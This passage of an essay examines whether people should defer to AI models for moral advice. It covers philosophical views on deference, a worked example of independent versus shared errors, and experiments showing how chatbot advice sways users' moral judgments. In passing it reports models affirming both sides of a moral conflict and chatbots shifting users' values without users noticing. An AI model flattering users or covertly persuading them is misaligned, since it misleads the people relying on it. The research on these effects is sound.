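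Understanding also matters to whether an action has moral worth, which for Hills means doing the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody said it was right does the right thing, but the action has no moral worth.

Hills thinks deferring falls short of an ideal, but one that many of us can't meet, and that people with good reason to think their judgment is too biased may do better to trust someone else. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) similarly accepts that understanding is better than testimony but denies that we should therefore refuse testimony. The objection is also weaker when a bias affects the judgment. A person who condemns an act only because of the case they read before it isn't judging from an understanding of the reasons, so they would lose little understanding by deferring on that question.

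### Recognising a better judge

In *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast interview by Pierson and Gibert, the philosopher Sarah McGrath agrees that moral deference is no more problematic in principle than deference about science. The difficulty is finding out whom to trust. We can check a weather app by looking outside, but when a utilitarian and a Kantian disagree, we can decide who is right only by using our own moral judgment. Pierson adds that people with poor judgment will tend to choose advisers who share their mistakes.

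McGrath thinks we have some evidence about whom to trust. If I have often disagreed with you and usually come to share your view after thinking about it, I have some reason to trust you the next time. McGrath also sees nothing odd in deferring when we are exhausted or have a personal stake in a quarrel. In those cases we only have to find someone without our handicap, not an expert.

Paired tests can show that a model lacks a particular bias, but not that it judges well. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites research by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas, and describes the models' moral stances as different but each internally consistent. Users therefore can't rely on consistency to decide which model to trust.

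### Why independent errors matter

Debiasing makes a model more accurate only if the training removes more errors than it creates, for example by making the model more willing to accept a user's framing. But accuracy is not the only thing that matters. A second opinion is more useful if the adviser makes different mistakes from ours. Imagine 100 yes–no moral questions that all have right answers. A person gets 70 right, a model gets 80 right, and their errors are independent, meaning that the model is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the person is. Then:

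- both right = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- both wrong = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06
- chance that a shared verdict is right = 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.06) ≈ 0.90

Now suppose that a shared bias makes the person and the model wrong on the same 15 questions, while their overall accuracy stays the same. On the other 85 questions, the person is then right on 70 and the model on 80. If their errors on those 85 are independent, both are right on 70 × 80 ÷ 85 ≈ 65.9 questions, and both are wrong on 15 × 5 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.9. The 15 biased questions bring the number both get wrong to 15.9, so when they agree, they are right only 81 percent of the time.

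| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65.9 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 15.9 |
| They disagree and the model is right | 24 | 14.1 |
| They disagree and the person is right | 14 | 4.1 |
| Chance that a shared verdict is right | 90% | 81% |
| Share of the person's errors that the model contradicts | 80% | 47% |

Removing the shared bias can therefore make the model a better second opinion even if its accuracy stays at 80 percent. If its 20 errors no longer cluster on the questions that the person gets wrong, the figures in the first column of the table apply instead of those in the second. The model then contradicts 24 of the person's 30 errors instead of about 14. It also disagrees with more of the person's right answers, so the person has more disagreements to think through.

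A less accurate model could be more useful in this role if its errors were independent of the person's. If it were right only 64 percent of the time, a shared verdict would be as reliable as one shared with the biased model. But nobody should defer to a model like that, because the person is more accurate alone.

Someone who always adopts the model's answer gains nothing from independence, since they will be right 80 percent of the time in either column. Independence helps only people who form their own view and then compare it with the model's answer. They also need to keep that view to themselves until the model has answered. If a model always repeated the user's stated opinion, their shared answer would be right 70 percent of the time, as often as the user alone.

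These figures are illustrative and don't come from any actual model. Complete independence is also unrealistic, because a model trained on human writing probably shares some human errors that no paired test has detected.

### The user tells the story

Even a perfectly debiased model has to rely on the user's account of the case. If Susan writes that her friends "tease a new girl who is a bit sensitive", a developer can train the model to discount the word "sensitive". But if Susan leaves out that her friends also hid the girl's shoes, training can't supply that fact. Her loyalty to her friends then affects the model's verdict as well as her own, so their errors are no longer independent.

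This objection applies to human advisers too, but a classmate might have seen the pranks or could talk to the girl. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva showed how much models' verdicts depend on the narrator's point of view, and *Recognition Without Authorization* cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that models tend to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. Susan and the girl could therefore each consult the same model and feel vindicated.

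Susan can reduce the problem by asking the model what other information it would need, or by having it retell the story as the girl might tell it. Better still, she could ask the girl. The first two steps may remind Susan of things she left out, but they can't supply facts she doesn't know.

### How people respond to moral advice from models

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether people do defer to a model, which is a different question from whether they should. Soon after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They then showed one of the answers to people who had to judge a trolley dilemma.

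In the version where a bystander pushes a stranger off a bridge, 63 percent approved after ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice and 25 percent after it argued against. When the researchers attributed the same text to a "moral advisor", the figures were 72 and 17 percent. Four in five participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but their answers also depended heavily on which advice they read. The analysis included only the 41 percent of recruits who could identify both the adviser and the advice afterwards, so the results may not apply to people who paid less attention.

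A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), tested whether ChatGPT's arguments had persuaded people. Its 1,269 participants received either the full answer or only the recommendation.

| Source and form of the advice | Approved the push when advised to | Approved the push when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
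| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", no argument | 78% | 19% |

The argument made no significant difference, regardless of the supposed source. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that lets them escape it. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, also found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's, though not on every kind of decision.

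In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others, rather than rare dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In their first study, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI, but the AI's advice persuaded them just as much. In the second, a real language model first gave participants either sensible or irrelevant advice, which made no difference to how much its later advice persuaded them. In the third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, but absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

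Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people judge each response separately and defer whenever the advice seems good enough. The third study can be read more charitably, since the reasons in an everyday dilemma are often obvious and a bare recommendation may prompt people to think of them unaided. Still, the second study is worrying for anyone who hopes that users will learn to trust better models more, because participants had seen the model give bad advice and followed it anyway.

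Advice can also have lasting effects. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. They had 124 people each discuss 20 dilemmas with one of the two. Afterwards, the group with the rule-based chatbot scored higher than the other group on respect for rules (*d* = 0.90) and the other group scored higher on concern for consequences (*d* = 0.98). Two weeks later the differences were smaller but still substantial, at 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

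*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports even larger shifts among 53 people, and the shifts grew over two weeks. The participants didn't realise the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they rated it no more convincing than a control chatbot that had no effect on their views.

These findings weaken McGrath's track-record test when the adviser is a chatbot. If I keep coming round to a friend's opinions after long reflection, the friend may well be wise. A model with the same record may only be persuasive, and I may not notice that it has influenced me.

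### Deferring to the developers

Lyu's experiment also shows how a developer's moral choices can spread to users. If developers train a model to disregard the difference between acting and allowing, a user who thinks this difference matters but follows its advice is deferring to the developers on a disputed moral question rather than getting help with a bias.

One reply is that every adviser's moral outlook comes from somewhere, and we still take advice from friends whose parents influenced them. This is a fair reply for uncontested features, such as the order of options. For contested features, developers could at least publish what they trained the model to ignore, so that users can take it into account.

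A friend advises only a few people, however, while a popular model advises millions, and the errors of the people who defer to it are no longer independent. Suppose each of the eleven members of an ethics committee is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. If they all adopt the answer of the same model, which is right 80 percent of the time, each member becomes more reliable, but the committee's accuracy falls to 80 percent. Real committee members share some biases, so their majority would do worse than 92 percent, but by all deferring to one model they would still lose the benefit of having eleven opinions.

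### More trust than the model deserves

A user might test a model by asking the same question in two different ways. If the model is right 80 percent of the time before debiasing and its errors under the two wordings are independent, getting the same answer twice raises the chance that it is right to 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or about 94 percent. If debiasing trains the model to always match its second answer to its first, the chance that the repeated answer is right is only 80 percent.

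Users may not know this, and could easily mistake repetition for confirmation. But people who ask only once can't tell whether a model is consistent. In the 2023 experiment, participants followed ChatGPT's advice even though it contradicted itself, because each saw only one answer. Consistency training would probably not change how much such users trust a model, but any remaining errors would push them all in the same direction instead of partly cancelling out.

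Queloz (2025) argues in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* that truth does not form a neat system, and that this limits what general-purpose AI moral advisers can do. This is another reason for caution, because if moral considerations sometimes conflict without tidy resolution, an adviser whose answers all fit together may have ignored some of them.

In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, cited by Landes, Francis and Everett, people judged a model's moral advice to be more thoughtful and correct than an expert's. Such ratings show that people like the advice, but it could still be wrong. A developer could tell users how often the model changes its answer in paired tests and warn them that this doesn't measure accuracy. But the warning may not help much, because participants in Landes, Francis and Everett's second study had much clearer evidence of a model's quality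 and did not adjust how closely they followed its advice.

### Using a model without deferring to it

A model can also help people judge for themselves. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish learning by deference from learning by inspiration. Sonja learns by deference if she takes Rahij's word that it is raining, and by inspiration if he points at the window and she sees the rain herself. Inspiration can work even when the source is unreliable. In another example, Rahij jokes that Sonja got the statistics wrong in her paper, and this makes her realise that she did.

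They want AI moral advisers to inspire users, partly because people who always defer may lose the ability to judge for themselves, as drivers who rely on GPS can lose their sense of direction. They favour "Socratic" advisers, which question users instead of telling them what to do.

One way to apply this to omission bias is to have the model restate a dilemma with the default reversed. Nadia's father has dementia and lives with her. A care home has offered him a place, which will go to someone else unless she accepts it by Friday, and she is inclined to let it go. She could proceed as follows:

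1. She writes down her answer and her reasons before consulting the model.
2. She asks the model to rewrite the case so that her father will move in on Friday unless she cancels, with everything else unchanged and no recommendation.
3. She checks that the new version is accurate. For example, it should not imply that a doctor has advised the move.
4. She answers the new version, preferably a day or two later.
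5. If the two answers lead to different outcomes, she asks herself whether it matters here that she would be arranging the move in one case and only allowing it in the other.

Suppose she would decline the place in the first version but would not cancel it in the second. She now knows that the default is influencing her, but not which answer is right. She may decide that the default is irrelevant and reconsider her father's needs. Or she may decide that it matters, perhaps because he would feel rejected if he learned that she had asked for the place.

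This procedure avoids several of the objections to deference. Nadia uses her own understanding of the reasons, as Hills recommends. She doesn't have to identify a moral expert, and she decides for herself whether the difference between acting and allowing matters. The model has to preserve the facts when it rewrites the story, but it doesn't have to be free of omission bias, so a strong ordinary model might rewrite it as well as a debiased one.

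The check has limits. If Nadia leaves out that her father has asked to go, both versions will omit it. She may also remember her first answer and repeat it just to be consistent. If she gives no weight to her father's wishes in either version, her answers will match and she will learn nothing.

A model could instead argue against the user's first answer. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that about a third of participants reversed their judgment of a trolley dilemma after reading a model's counterargument. We can't tell whether these changes were improvements without knowing which judgments were right. Nadia could guard against being talked out of a good answer by asking for the strongest argument for each side.

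People seem willing to let an adviser challenge them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose between three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. The most popular adviser, with 40 percent of choices, argued from the values the participant ranked highest but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. But participants were warier of giving the advisers control. In new tasks, they rejected all three in 12 percent of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38 percent when it would act for them.

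| Use of the model | What the model has to get right | Does it help if the model lacks the user's bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Full deference | The verdict, more often than the user | Only if this makes it more accurate |
| Second opinion | The verdict, more often than chance | Yes, because agreement then means more |
| Arguing against the user | Reasons worth considering | Somewhat, if the bias would hide some reasons |
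| Reversing the default | The facts of the case | Hardly |

Full deference makes most sense when a decision is urgent, a known bias is likely to affect the user, and there is good evidence that the model does better on such decisions. An exhausted nurse who has to decide quickly which of two patients to see first might reasonably follow a model that ignores the order of their files, if doctors with different moral views have checked its rankings. Nadia has less reason to defer, because she has until Friday and knows her father far better than any model does.

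Researchers have not yet shown that reversing the default helps people like Nadia. The experiments on advice measured how far the advice moved people's judgments, but not whether those judgments became less dependent on a bias trigger. Researchers could test this by having people practise with a model, then giving them new paired cases to answer without it several weeks later.
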